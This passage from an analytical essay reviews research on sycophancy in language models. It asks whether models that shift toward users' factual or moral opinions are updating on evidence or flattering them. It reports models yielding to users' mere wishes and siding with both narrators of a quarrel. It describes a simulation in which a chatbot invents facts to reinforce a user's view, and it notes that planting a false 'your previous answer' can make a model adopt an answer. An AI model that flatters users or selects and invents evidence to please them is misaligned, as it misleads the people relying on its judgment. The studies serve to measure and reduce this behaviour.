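Models can respond to a reason that only appears to support a claim. Shapira and colleagues had users tell two small open-weight models that the answer should be a certain option "because the wording rules out the other choices", which explains nothing. Llama 3.1 8B gave way 90% of the time, compared with 85% when the user pushed back without a reason. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate rose from 38% to 72%. A bigger shift after an argument is therefore a sign of updating only if the argument gives a real reason. Researchers could test this on the care-home case by comparing the effect of an empty reason, such as that the wrongness "follows from the nature of promises", with the effect of an argument that someone could assess.

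Shapira and colleagues also tried a form of influence that could provide a cleaner test of accommodation than the one they ran. Some users stated only which answer they wanted, not which they believed, in phrases such as "I really want the answer to be" or "I'd be pleased if you said" a certain option. Wanting a particular answer to a chemistry question is not evidence that it is correct, so the wish has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should have no effect.

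| How often the model gave way | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| User states a belief or a doubt | 57% | 51% |
| User states a wish | 58% | 74% |
| Belief or doubt, after an instruction to check claims | 22% | 48% |
| Wish, after the same instruction | 4% | 42% |

These models shifted toward the user's answer at least as often when the user expressed a wish as when the user stated a belief. Too much trust in users' claims can't easily explain this, because a user who expresses a wish makes no claim about which answer is right. The models may have been trying to please the user, or they may have favored whichever option the user mentioned. A control in which the user mentions an option neutrally ("I haven't thought about C yet") would help distinguish these explanations.

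The last two rows come from prompts with an instruction to avoid being overly agreeable and to consider whether the user's claim was correct. In both models the instruction reduced the effect of wishes much more than the effect of beliefs, so the two effects are at least partly separable. But it also lowered Llama's accuracy on a standard test of academic knowledge from 57% to 36%.

A wish needs more careful handling in ethics because it may reveal something relevant to what the user should do. If the care-home user says "I hope you'll tell me it's fine", for example, they may be exhausted. But the wish is not a reason to think they believe the move is fine, and if the model already knows how tired they are, it should not change its estimate of the probability that the move is permissible.

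### What it costs to resist the user

Training a model to defer less can also make it worse at learning from good evidence. Ma and colleagues trained their four models to keep correct answers under pressure by showing them pairs of replies and rewarding the preferred one. This reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. In 9 of those 12, the model also became less likely to correct a wrong answer when given evidence in at least one of two forms, a reference note or the same content supplied by the user. The worst case was Llama 3.1 on a set of claims to verify, where yielding fell by 33 percentage points, but corrections fell by 54 points after a reference note and by 49 when the user supplied the content.

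Training Llama 3.1 to accept evidence had the opposite drawback. On arithmetic problems, it raised the model's corrections after a reference note by 15 points, but also raised its yielding to pressure by almost 12. Training on both goals together did better, but still failed to improve both abilities in 7 of the 16 combinations. The two goals don't always conflict. On questions about little-known people and things, training Llama 3.1 only to resist pressure cut its yielding by 42 points and also raised its corrections by about 10.

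Shapira and colleagues report a similar pattern in much stronger models. Half of the questions in this comparison were ones the model had first got wrong, and on these the user or the source suggested the right answer.

| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a credible source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 is the better model if judged only by the first column. But it hardly distinguished a credible source from a user, and it rejected most credible suggestions, including correct ones. Sonnet 5 accepted far too many suggestions from users, but it responded more strongly to the difference in credibility.

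Opus 5 may also have been more confident in its answers, and a confident model should shift less no matter who disagrees. To account for this, Shapira and colleagues also changed the instructions while keeping the model the same. The new instructions warned only about users, but models that then followed users less also followed credible sources less. The two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the four frontier models, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

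A chatbot that never moved from 0.7 would therefore pass every test for yielding, but it might also ignore the sister's offer to move in. A fair test of the care-home chatbot must include information that should change its answer.

### What the model's internal parts reveal

The conflict may arise because a model uses the same parts to yield to pressure and to update on evidence. In one dataset, Ma and colleagues identified the 50 individual units of one type that contributed most to each behavior, and the two sets shared 32 to 45 units, depending on the model. They also compared how pressure and evidence changed the model's internal activity on average. Across models and datasets, the directions of the two changes had a similarity of 0.40 to 0.84, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

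In each of two small models, Shapira and colleagues found 1,000 parameters, out of billions, that supported deference to users, and set them to zero. Llama 3.1 8B then gave way to users' beliefs and doubts 38% of the time instead of 57%, with little loss on tests of other abilities. It also moved less than half as far as before, in log odds, toward correct answers from reliable sources, although no such source was used to choose the parameters. When the researchers repeated the search using only reliable sources, about a third of the parameters were the same, compared with about 1% for a search based on plain factual recall.

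This overlap is evidence against the idea that models have a separate flattery mechanism that a developer could remove without affecting anything else. It doesn't show that deference is honest updating, because training on human ratings could have made a model more agreeable by making it more willing to adopt any claim it reads. The model would then respond to users and textbooks through the same mechanism, even though training for approval had produced it.

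Some parts of a model seem to be specific to one kind of influence. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small set of heads brings in the user's opinion several layers before the model arrives at an answer, and disabling them removes most of the agreement while barely affecting accuracy. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same when the user described the answer without naming it, but only four were the same when the user said just "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" That reply worked largely through other heads, several of which seem to suppress the model's original answer. An experiment that uses "Are you sure?" may therefore show little about how a model responds to "I think it would be wrong".

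In *When Truth Is Overridden*, opinions phrased with "I" and with "they" also had nearly unrelated effects inside the model. A model would have to distinguish between speakers to weigh its sources sensibly, so this difference doesn't by itself indicate flattery.

It is doubtful that any of this carries over to moral views. Shapira and colleagues tested their altered models on posts from a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and counted how often pressure from the user reversed the model's verdict. Removing the 1,000 parameters lowered the rate only from 33% to 28% in Llama and from 54% to 52% in Qwen, a much smaller drop than on factual questions. They found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism leads models to defer on facts and to validate users' moral views excessively. The argument that deference is excessive updating is therefore much weaker for the care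 home example than for the chemistry example.

### Combining the tests

Each test has an innocent or a guilty explanation that another test can help to exclude. If the care-home chatbot moves further for the user than for the user's sister, for example, it may think that the user knows the parent better. If it moves equally far when the user merely expresses a hope, that explanation fails. The tests lead to different expectations for a model that weighs opinions properly, one that overrates every claim it reads, and one that suits the user:

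| Change to the conversation | Weighs opinions properly | Overrates every claim | Suits the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equally well-placed sister holds the opinion | same shift | same shift | smaller shift |
| The user will never see the answer | same shift | same shift | smaller shift, unless agreeing is a habit |
| The opinion comes from a better judge | larger shift | larger shift | little change |
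| The user states a hope instead of an opinion | no shift | little or no shift | similar shift |

A real model may combine these tendencies, so its results may fall between the columns. The first two columns are also nearly the same. Together, the tests can provide strong evidence that a shift is or isn't an attempt to please, but they can't show whether a model that passes them gives opinions the right weight.

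Telling the two apart requires measuring the size of the shift, and a small addition to Atwell and colleagues' method would help. Besides asking the chatbot about the facts, researchers could ask it how likely this user would be to say "wrong" if the move were wrong, and how likely if it were permissible. Suppose the chatbot answers 55% and 45%. The likelihood ratio is then 1.22, so its credence that the move is permissible should fall from 0.7 to about 0.66. If it falls to 0.55 instead, the chatbot has given the user's opinion more weight than its own estimates of the user justify. Researchers could establish this without knowing whether the move is wrong.

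A chatbot could also pass this test by overestimating the user's judgment. On factual questions, researchers could compare its estimate with how often users turn out to be right. They have no such record for the care home question, but they can check whether the chatbot would make the same estimate of the sister's judgment, and whether it still trusts the user as much when the user says "I think it's fine".

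## What happens when users tell models their moral views?

Most tests that try to separate rational updating from sycophancy have used factual questions, but several experiments from 2025 and 2026 used moral ones. In the most direct experiment, a user's stated view changed the models' advice only slightly on average. How the user described the situation affected the advice much more, even when the user stated no view.

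### A user's view in a moral dilemma

Tennant and colleagues simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas, half from everyday life and half about risky choices an AI agent might face. Each dilemma had one consideration for an action and one against it, and reasonable people could disagree about what to do. In one, a user with little money for a charity event wonders whether to buy cheap supplies made in sweatshops.

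To bring in the user's view, the researchers scripted the model's first reply as "Well, what do you think you should do?" The user answered that they thought they should take the action, or that they should not. The conversation continued until the user asked, "So what do I do?" Gemini 3.1 Pro, also one of the models tested, scored the final advice from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it"). Its scores exactly matched human raters' scores 86% of the time, and the human raters matched each other 94% of the time.

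Tennant and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro moved toward the user's view by 0.04 to 0.13 points on average, or 2% to 6.5% of the scale, compared with conversations in which the user stated no view. The two Gemini models moved the most. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift. Its advice seemed to move away from the user's view when the user opposed an action in the AI-agent dilemmas, but this could have been chance. *The Moral Cost of Agreement* (2026) also found uneven effects, with strongly positive user ratings having little influence or even moving models the other way. Newer models have since replaced all four that Tennant and colleagues tested.

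New facts moved the models' advice by up to 0.66 points on average in the everyday dilemmas, about five times the largest average effect of an opinion. In one conversation, a user who wanted to expose a resort's bad practices added that armed guards would search every departing guest. A remark about the weather had no effect, so the models weren't reacting to just any extra message.

Claude responded least to new facts. In the AI-agent dilemmas, a new reason in favor of an action moved its advice by only 0.15 points. Its resistance to opinions may therefore be partly a general tendency not to change its answers. Claude Opus 5 showed a similar tendency in tests by Shapira and colleagues, where it rejected most credible sources as well as most users.

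### How reliable a user would justify the shift?

Tennant and colleagues count any shift toward the user's view as a failure because they treat that view as morally irrelevant. They compare a model that shifts to one that gets 4 for 3 + 1 but 5 for 1 + 3. The comparison suits their tests of order, where both conversations contain the same information, better than it suits opinions, where one conversation contains a sentence that the other lacks. They also argue that a model should offer the best arguments available rather than devise arguments for a conclusion the user prefers. That is a good reason not to tailor arguments, but it doesn't show that the user's opinion isn't evidence.

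One way to test their premise is to work backward from a shift to the user who would justify it. If the user is equally reliable whichever way the truth lies, then

*implied likelihood ratio = odds of the user's view after the shift / odds of it before*

*implied reliability = ratio / (1 + ratio)*

Suppose we read the advice scale as a credence, so that −1 becomes 0 and 1 becomes 1. The largest average shift, 0.13 points, is then a change of 0.065. A model that starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.565 has gone from even odds to odds of 1.3 to 1, which is right for a user who judges such questions correctly 56.5% of the time. A model that already leans against the user needs a somewhat better judge to justify the same shift:

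| Model's credence before the user disagrees | Reliability implied by a drop of 0.02 | Reliability implied by a drop of 0.065 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52% | 56.5% |
| 0.7 | 52% | 57% |
| 0.9 | 55% | 64% |

Users don't have to be very reliable to justify shifts of this size. In the care-home case, the largest average shift would take the chatbot from 0.7 to 0.635, which would be too small a drop if the user were right 60% of the time. The shift would be excessive only if the user's judgment were barely better than chance, or if the model's initial view already reflected opinions like the user's. The second condition is somewhat plausible here, since the dilemmas are short and of familiar kinds. But they describe the user's own situation, so it might be reasonable to assume that the user knows more about it than they have said.

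The calculation is only an illustration, because the scale measures how strongly the model recommends an action, not the probability it assigns to the action being right. The user also asks what to do, and their conviction may be a good reason to change the advice even if the moral verdict stays the same.

Averages can also hide bad individual answers. The largest shifts in single cases were 1.5 points, three quarters of the scale. If the scale is read as a credence, the easiest shift of that size to justify is from 0.875 to 0.125, and even that would require a user who is right 98% of the time, which is far more trust than a stranger's one-sentence opinion deserves. Some of these extreme cases may be noise, since the same models also changed their verdicts when the researchers only reordered the considerations or split them across messages. The conversations with a user's view also contained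 an extra exchange. Comparing "I think I should" directly with "I think I should not" would remove that difference.

### Do the justifications shift too?

Tennant and colleagues think the models changed their reasoning as well as their verdicts, and call this "moral deliberative sycophancy". They used a language model to detect "rationalizing" language, meaning reasoning that explicitly justifies the user's preferred view. It found more of this language in conversations where the user had stated a view, especially in the reply immediately afterward. The models that shifted more toward their users also used more of this language.

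A model that honestly changed its verdict would be expected to give different reasons, but so would a model that settled on the user's conclusion and then looked for support. The second would be worrying, but the different reasons alone don't show which happened. We would also expect less of this language when users state no view, because they give the model no preferred conclusion to justify.

One of the published conversations shows how hard such replies are to classify. When the user leaned toward buying the sweatshop goods, Gemini 3.1 Pro explained why that choice made sense, but also gave the case against it and suggested compromises. It finally advised buying the goods, and listed the user's feeling that buying was practical as one of the reasons. That may give the user's opinion too much weight, but the user can at least see that it played a part.

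A more telling test would be whether a model weighs the same consideration differently depending on the user's view. If it describes the harm to sweatshop workers as remote when the user wants to buy the product and grave when the user doesn't, the user's opinion about whether to buy can't easily justify the difference. The difference would be especially suspicious if the model gave no sign in either conversation that the user's view had influenced it.

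### Distance, ownership and numbers

Wang and Koch studied when models yield to opposing moral views. They used 78 moral dilemmas and eight models, from GPT-4o and the small Qwen2.5 7B to GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model first answered on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers then presented an opposing view and varied how far it was from the model's answer, who supposedly held it, or how many others shared it.

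In the experiment on distance, each model saw its earlier answer and a persuasive argument for a different one. When the new answer was at most two steps away, the models moved 30% to 50% of the way toward it on average. When it was four or more steps away, they moved only 7% to 24% of the way. In 157 trials at this longer distance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never put any extra probability on the new answer.

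A large disagreement can be a good reason to distrust its source, as with the $450 share of the restaurant bill. But here the models received arguments they could assess directly, and differences in the arguments' persuasiveness explained little of the effect. The models may also have had stronger grounds for extreme answers, and an opposing view can be six steps away only if the model started at one end of the scale. Wang and Koch controlled for this, and distance still mattered in most models.

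To test attribution, they planted an answer that the model had not favored and presented it as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. They then counted how often the planted answer became more probable than the model's original one:

| Model | The model's own previous answer | The user's | Another AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
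| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 61% |

The differences were much smaller in the newer models. For GPT-5.4, the gap between an answer attributed to itself and one attributed to another AI was 5 percentage points. Wang and Koch traced most of the effect to the word "your" in "your previous answer". Models that had adopted a planted answer often kept it even after reading an argument for their original one. Seven of the eight models did so in 26% to 47% of cases, and Qwen2.5 in 86%. A care-home user could exploit this by writing, "You told me last week that it would be wrong," or trigger it by accident if they misremembered an earlier conversation.

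The experiment on numbers placed a model in a discussion with three copies of itself, to which the researchers had assigned positions. The figures below give the change in the probability of the model's initial answer after it had read the others' arguments:

| Model | Three supporters | One supporter, two opponents | Three opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.15 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | +0.17 | +0.31 | −0.13 |
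| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.32 | +0.39 | +0.25 |
| Phi-4 | +0.25 | −0.09 | −0.36 |

Phi-4, one of the weaker models, became less confident with each additional opponent. The other three became more confident when two supporters turned into opponents. If each participant's opinion is even slightly good evidence, their confidence should have fallen. A third opponent did lower confidence sharply in all three models, which counts against the explanation that the opponents' arguments were weak enough to raise confidence, since a third opponent should then have raised it further. The pattern resembles a well-known finding that people resist a majority much better when they have one ally.

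Wang and Koch conclude that these patterns aren't rational. They think models learned them from text written by people, who defend positions they have already taken and follow the crowd. They write, "Proximity, ownership, and headcount are not forms of evidence." This is too sweeping, since several independent opinions are stronger evidence than one, and one's own earlier conclusion can be evidence if one remembers thinking it through. But neither point justifies the effects that Wang and Koch found. The copies' positions were assigned rather than independent, the models had never given the answers that the word "your" attributed to them, and no sensible rule makes two opponents more reassuring than two supporters. A model couldn't have known all of this, but it needed no hidden information to avoid the last mistake.

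The experiments don't test where the patterns came from. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect support for the idea that models pick them up by imitation. The study measured sycophancy in three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. After training on example answers but before training on people's preferences, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of what it would be after preference training. Later stages still raised agreement with users' opinions, by 9 points in one model and 14 in another. The study is about sycophancy in general, so it can't show whether imitation explains the effects of distance or the word "your".

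### Following good and bad advice equally

Ideally, a model would follow good moral advice more often than bad. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether nine models do this, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, all now old. The models answered 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two options. They then saw the same questions with a note reporting that experts or a majority of respondents favored one option. A note was helpful if it favored the answer scored as correct, and misleading if it favored the other.

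| Questions | Corrected a wrong answer after a helpful note | Gave up a right answer after a misleading note | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 40.2% | 31.8% | 1.58 |
| Moral | 36.8% | 37.1% | 1.04 |

(The last column averages the nine models' individual ratios, so it can differ from the first figure divided by the second.) Kim and Flanigan conclude that models don't distinguish misleading moral pressure from helpful moral pressure, since they follow both about equally often.

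However, the moral ratio was almost bound to be about 1, because before seeing any note the models matched the test's moral answers only 50.3% of the time, which is about chance. A helpful note to a model that is "wrong" and a misleading note to a model that is "right" both recommend the option the model didn't choose. They differ only in whether the test counts that option as correct. If a model's answers are unrelated to the test's, it has no basis for treating the two notes differently. The ratio could exceed 1 only if the model's "right" answers were harder to change than its "wrong" ones, even though it chose between them at chance. On factual questions, the models started out right 69% of the time, so they had some basis for telling helpful notes from misleading ones.

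The models' poor performance is odd. At least seven of the nine gave the same answer on most of the moral questions, but on those questions they matched the test's answers only about 51% of the time. A shared but mistaken moral outlook should match the test much more or much less often than chance. One possible explanation is an error in converting the questions to two options. Another is that the models shared a habit of choosing the option labeled A. This would produce both the agreement and the chance-level score, because the researchers made each letter correct half the time.

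The experiment is more informative about how strongly endorsements influence moral answers. The models abandoned more than a third of their answers after a note that gave no reasons. The share rose to about half when the models wrote one or two sentences of reasoning first, and an instruction not to conform to outside consensus reduced it to about a sixth. But none of the notes mentioned the user. The strongest notes cited award-winning authorities or a near-unanimous consensus, and a model that was only guessing would have had good reason to follow them if it believed them. The results are therefore weak evidence of what a model does when one user writes "I think it would be wrong."

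### Both sides of a quarrel

People describing a quarrel usually reveal which side they are on. ELEPHANT, a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, tests whether models side with whoever is telling the story. It uses 1,591 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In each case, readers had cleared the poster and someone else was clearly at fault. GPT-4o rewrote each post from the other person's perspective. Models then had to say whether the narrator was in the wrong in both the original and the rewritten version, without explaining their answer.

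On average, eleven models told the narrators of *both* versions that they had done nothing wrong in 48% of the conflicts. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama 3 8B. All of these models are out of date. Cheng and colleagues argue that the test doesn't depend on any particular moral outlook, because someone with consistent values would take only one side.

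That argument requires the facts to stay the same, but they often changed. GPT-4o's instructions were to change the perspective, with no requirement to preserve the facts. In one original post, a man's mother-in-law screams at his wife until she takes their crying baby out of the car seat on the highway. The rewritten post begins with the mother-in-law yelling at a son-in-law who "refused to do anything" to calm the baby. In another, a teenager complains that their mother went to a sports bar without making dinner. In the mother's version, the outing is a "much-needed night" with coworkers. A reader who saw only one version of either story could reasonably side with its narrator.

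Alexis Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, examined the rewritten posts and found that 52% had lost important details. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate of siding with both narrators by 13 percentage points, but the rate remained substantial. This was a five-week project on two DeepSeek models, so the size of the correction may differ for other models. The required answer is also crude, because it doesn't let a model say that both people are partly to blame or that neither is.

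Even with the same facts, two narrators would select and describe them differently. A good adviser would allow for this by considering what the other person might say. A model that takes each story at face value will clear both narrators, even without a tendency to please users. Cheng and colleagues found some support for this explanation when they rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the user was no longer the narrator. GPT-4o's rate fell only from 40% to 35%, and Llama 3.3 70B's did not fall. This suggests that the story's slant matters much more than whether the user tells it.

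A more recent test suggests that the 48% may not describe what ordinary users see. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) gave 1,000 of the same pairs to four models, both through the developer interface and, in May 2026, through the public app or website.

| Model | Cleared both narrators, developer interface | Cleared both narrators, public app |
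|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

The faults in the rewritten posts can't explain these differences, because both versions of each model received the same posts. Companies add instructions and other features to their apps, and some of these may encourage warmth or agreement. Klem and Peters could not tell which features were responsible. They suggest that a Chinese cultural emphasis on harmony may partly explain DeepSeek's unusual result, but the same company also made the version with the 82% rate.

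Most of the other experiments used the developer interface, so the small shifts that Tennant and colleagues measured might be larger or smaller in the corresponding apps.

### The same story, with the user as the narrator

In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) avoid the main weakness of ELEPHANT by changing who the narrator is without rewriting the story. They tested seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all since superseded, on 200 posts from the same forum. In one condition they asked the model to evaluate "the narrator's actions". In the other they sent it the same post as a message from the user.

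When the narrator was the user, the models withheld between 28% (Claude) and 46% (Llama 3.3 70B) of the negative judgments they had otherwise made. They very rarely shifted the other way. Llama, for example, had judged the narrator to be in the wrong in 175 of the 200 posts. When the narrator was the user, it withheld that judgment in about 81 of the 175 and became critical in only one of the other 25.

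The story was worded identically in both conditions, so new facts can't explain the difference. But only the first condition asked the model for an evaluation, while the second gave it just the post. Many posts on the forum end by asking whether the writer was in the wrong, but others may read more like a confession or an anecdote. The scoring also had only two categories, so a reply that offered sympathy without judgment counted as clearing the user. Some of the gap could therefore come from the difference in task. A better comparison would ask "Was this wrong?" in both conditions and change only whose story it was.

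Another part of the same study avoids this problem by comparing replies to users with other replies to users. The researchers told the model how the user had been feeling lately, or had the user mention it earlier in the conversation. This made most of the models withhold criticism more often, by 17 to 25 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Loneliness and distress had the largest effects. The models often avoided taking a position instead of endorsing what the user had done.

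One of the posts came from a juror who recognized the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it, and pushed the jury toward a conviction. The juror's sadness is a reason to word a reply carefully, but it isn't evidence that the juror acted rightly. Like a political label in the persona experiments, it gives the model information only about the user, not the case. Accommodation therefore seems a better description of these replies than of the small shifts that follow a stated opinion. If the care-home user mentions feeling lonely, the chatbot might drop a criticism it would have made of anyone else in the same position, even though the user has given no opinion to weigh.

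## What should a model tell the user after updating on the user's opinion?

A chatbot can give a user's opinion the right weight and still mislead the user by reporting the result as plain agreement. People often ask a chatbot for a second opinion. If it replies "I agree, it would be wrong," the care-home user may take this for an independent judgment, when the chatbot agrees only because the user stated their view first.

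### One opinion counted five times

Suppose the user is 0.6 confident that the move would be wrong, and that this time the chatbot has no leaning and starts at 0.5. The user's odds are 1.5 to 1. The chatbot multiplies its own even odds by 1.5 and also arrives at 0.6, which is correct if the user judges as well as their confidence implies. The user then treats the chatbot's 0.6 as new evidence, multiplies their odds by 1.5 again and rises to about 0.69. If both do the same once more, the figures go as follows:

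| Step | User's credence in "wrong" | Chatbot's credence in "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| The chatbot updates on the user's opinion | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The user counts the chatbot's agreement as evidence | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| The chatbot counts the user's 0.69 as a new opinion | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| The user counts the chatbot's 0.77 as evidence | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The user's final odds are 1.5 to the fifth power, as if five people had each independently reached a credence of 0.6. But only one person had, and nobody has added any evidence since. A third round would raise the user's credence above 0.99.

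The user makes the first mistake by treating the chatbot's agreement as evidence. After hearing 0.6, the chatbot would have moved to 0.6 whether or not the act was wrong, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1. The chatbot then makes a mistake when it treats the user's 0.69 as new evidence, because the rise from 0.6 came only from its own answer. Even if the chatbot had stayed at 0.6, a user who counted its agreement a second time would have reached 0.77. Correct updating by the chatbot therefore slows the loop but can't stop it unless the user knows where the agreement came from.

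People usually handle this well with each other. When a friend who has never met the parent says "Well, you'd know best," hardly anyone mistakes it for a second opinion. That mistake is easier to make with a chatbot that has just written several paragraphs about promises.

### Rational users who talk themselves into a falsehood

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar loop in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, using a factual question, such as whether vaccines are safe. The simulated user obeys Bayes' rule and starts with a credence of 0.5. In each round, the user states an opinion, choosing a side with probability equal to their current credence in it. The chatbot privately looks at two facts, each of which points toward the truth with probability 0.6, and tells the user about one. An impartial chatbot reports one at random.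 A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user just stated, even if it has to invent a fact.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy, from a chatbot that never flatters to one that always does. They counted how often the user became at least 99% confident of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half the conversations with one that always flattered. The rate was significantly higher even when the chatbot flattered in 10% of its replies. A chatbot that invented facts at random, without regard to the user's opinion, did less harm at every level.

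Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. Limiting the chatbot to true facts reduced the spiraling, but it could still mislead users by choosing which facts to mention. Telling users that the chatbot might be flattering them, and having them estimate how often from its replies, also helped. Users could detect a chatbot that flattered most of the time, but one that flattered in 10% to 50% of its replies still caused significantly more spiraling than an impartial one. When the researchers combined the remedies, a flattering chatbot limited to true facts misled informed users more often than one that could make things up, presumably because carefully chosen truths are harder to detect.

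The phrase "even in ideal Bayesians" needs some qualification. In the first simulations, the user reasons perfectly but falsely assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Informed users don't make that assumption, and Bayes' rule limits how often they can go badly wrong. When they are 99% confident, they should be mistaken at most about 1% of the time, so no more than about 1% of their conversations can end in a spiral, averaged over the levels of flattery they consider possible. That is a small risk for one person, but Chandra and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people.

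If a chatbot honestly updates toward "wrong" on the user's word and then lists mainly the considerations that support its new leaning, it may behave much like the truthful flatterer, even though it is not choosing evidence to please anyone. Each consideration may be sound, but the user will not know that the chatbot would have listed different ones before it heard the user's opinion.

### Looking for a rule with a chatbot's help

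An experiment with 557 people suggests that the loop does not require flattering words. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, adapted a classic puzzle in which participants see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to discover the rule behind them. Most people guess something too narrow, such as "numbers that go up by two". Here the rule was simply that all three numbers must be even. Participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, received another sequence from GPT-5.1, and repeated this until they had made three guesses. The researchers varied how the model chose its sequences, all of which were supposed to fit the true rule in the first three conditions below:

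| How the model chose its sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To conflict with the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no instructions on choosing them | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Left to itself, the model had about the same effect as one with instructions to confirm every guess. Participants became a little surer and hardly ever found the rule. (In a fifth group, where the model had instructions to praise participants enthusiastically, 11.8% found it.)

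Batista and Griffiths also prove that a rational user would not notice anything wrong. Suppose a user gives one rule a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, and names each rule to the chatbot with that same probability. A chatbot that draws its examples from whichever rule the user names will produce each kind of example exactly as often as the user expects to see it. On average, the user's later credences will equal the original ones, as they should with real evidence. But any one user is likely to become steadily more confident in a single rule, even though the examples contain no information about which rule is true.

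The random sequences did better than those chosen to contradict the participant, which suggests that it matters more for a second opinion to be independent than to disagree. The size of the drop in confidence is less certain, because 16.1% of the random group gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% of the group whose guesses the model confirmed. The puzzle is also abstract, participants had nothing at stake, and it has a correct answer, which a question about a promise to a parent may not have.

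### Agreeable and neutral advisers on moral dilemmas

Only one of these three studies is about moral questions. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, asked 31 people in South Korea to discuss three dilemmas with GPT-4o, which was already an old model by then. In one, a friend has confessed to a crime that an innocent person is suspected of. The others concern a friend's unfaithful fiancé and a sibling whose failing business needs money. Participants chose what to do and rated their confidence before and after each conversation.

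Each participant received three styles of reply, one for each dilemma. The "active" style praised the participant's choice and disparaged the alternative. The "passive" style withheld judgment and stressed that the decision was the participant's. The "neutral" style presented the advantages and disadvantages of both options and questioned the participant's view.

| Style | Average change in confidence (percentage points) | Openness on the "dogmatism" items (out of 7, higher is more open) |
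|---|---|---|
| Active | +9.0 | 4.09 |
| Passive | +8.4 | 4.29 |
| Neutral | +4.7 | 5.18 |

Participants changed their choice in only three of the 93 conversations (3.2%). The conversations mainly made them surer of what they already thought, and the agreeable styles did so about twice as much as the neutral one. The dilemmas have no agreed answers, so nobody can say how much of this extra confidence was unjustified. But on average, participants said they were less willing to consider other views after the agreeable styles than after the neutral one, which suggests that the extra confidence didn't come from thinking more carefully about the question.

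Many participants found the passive style insincere, and one summed it up as "whatever choice you make is up to you". Others took its silence as approval, so a chatbot that avoids taking sides may still push users toward the view they started with. Participants found the neutral style's questions uncomfortable at first, and some who had already decided wanted only reassurance. The sample was small, and the conversations were short and about imaginary problems. The model also had instructions to agree or to question, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model updates on a user's opinion and says so.

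### What the chatbot could report instead

Return to the usual figures, with the chatbot at 0.3 for "wrong" before the user speaks and the user at 0.6. If the two views are independent, multiplying their odds gives 0.39, and that is where both should end up. Whether the user gets there depends on what the chatbot reports:

| What the chatbot reports | User's credence in "wrong" afterward |
|---|---|
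| Nothing | 0.60 |
| The view it held before the user spoke (0.30) | 0.39 |
| Its updated view (0.39), without explanation | 0.49 |
| Its updated view (0.39), explained so that the user can discount their own part in it | 0.39 |

In the third row the user counts their own opinion twice and is left almost undecided, when the combined evidence favors "permissible".

A chatbot that only advises this user could update correctly on the user's opinion and still answer with the view it formed before hearing that opinion. The user already has their own opinion and whatever they know about the parent, so repeating that evidence to them would add nothing to the chatbot's separate judgment. The chatbot would need the updated view if it had to act on the question itself, or if the user's sister asked for advice.

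Under this policy, the chatbot can seem stubborn or inattentive to a user who says "I think it would be wrong" and then hears it repeat "I lean toward permissible." If the chatbot has moved from 0.3 to 0.39, presenting 0.3 as its current view would also be misleading, so it has to make clear that 0.3 was its view before it heard the user's opinion. That is easy in the care-home case, because the chatbot gave its first answer before the user gave an opinion. When users state their opinion in their first message, a developer could run the model on a copy of the message with the opinion removed, but opinions are often hard to separate from facts, as in "I'd be abandoning my mother," which mixes the two.

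The chatbot could tell the user that its view changed and why. It could say that it had leaned toward judging the move permissible, that it is now less sure because the user knows the parent, and that it has found no new reason against the move. This is the most informative policy, and it usually takes only a sentence or two. But it would become tiresome if applied to every preference a user expressed. Someone choosing between two thank-you presents doesn't need to know how the chatbot's confidence changed.

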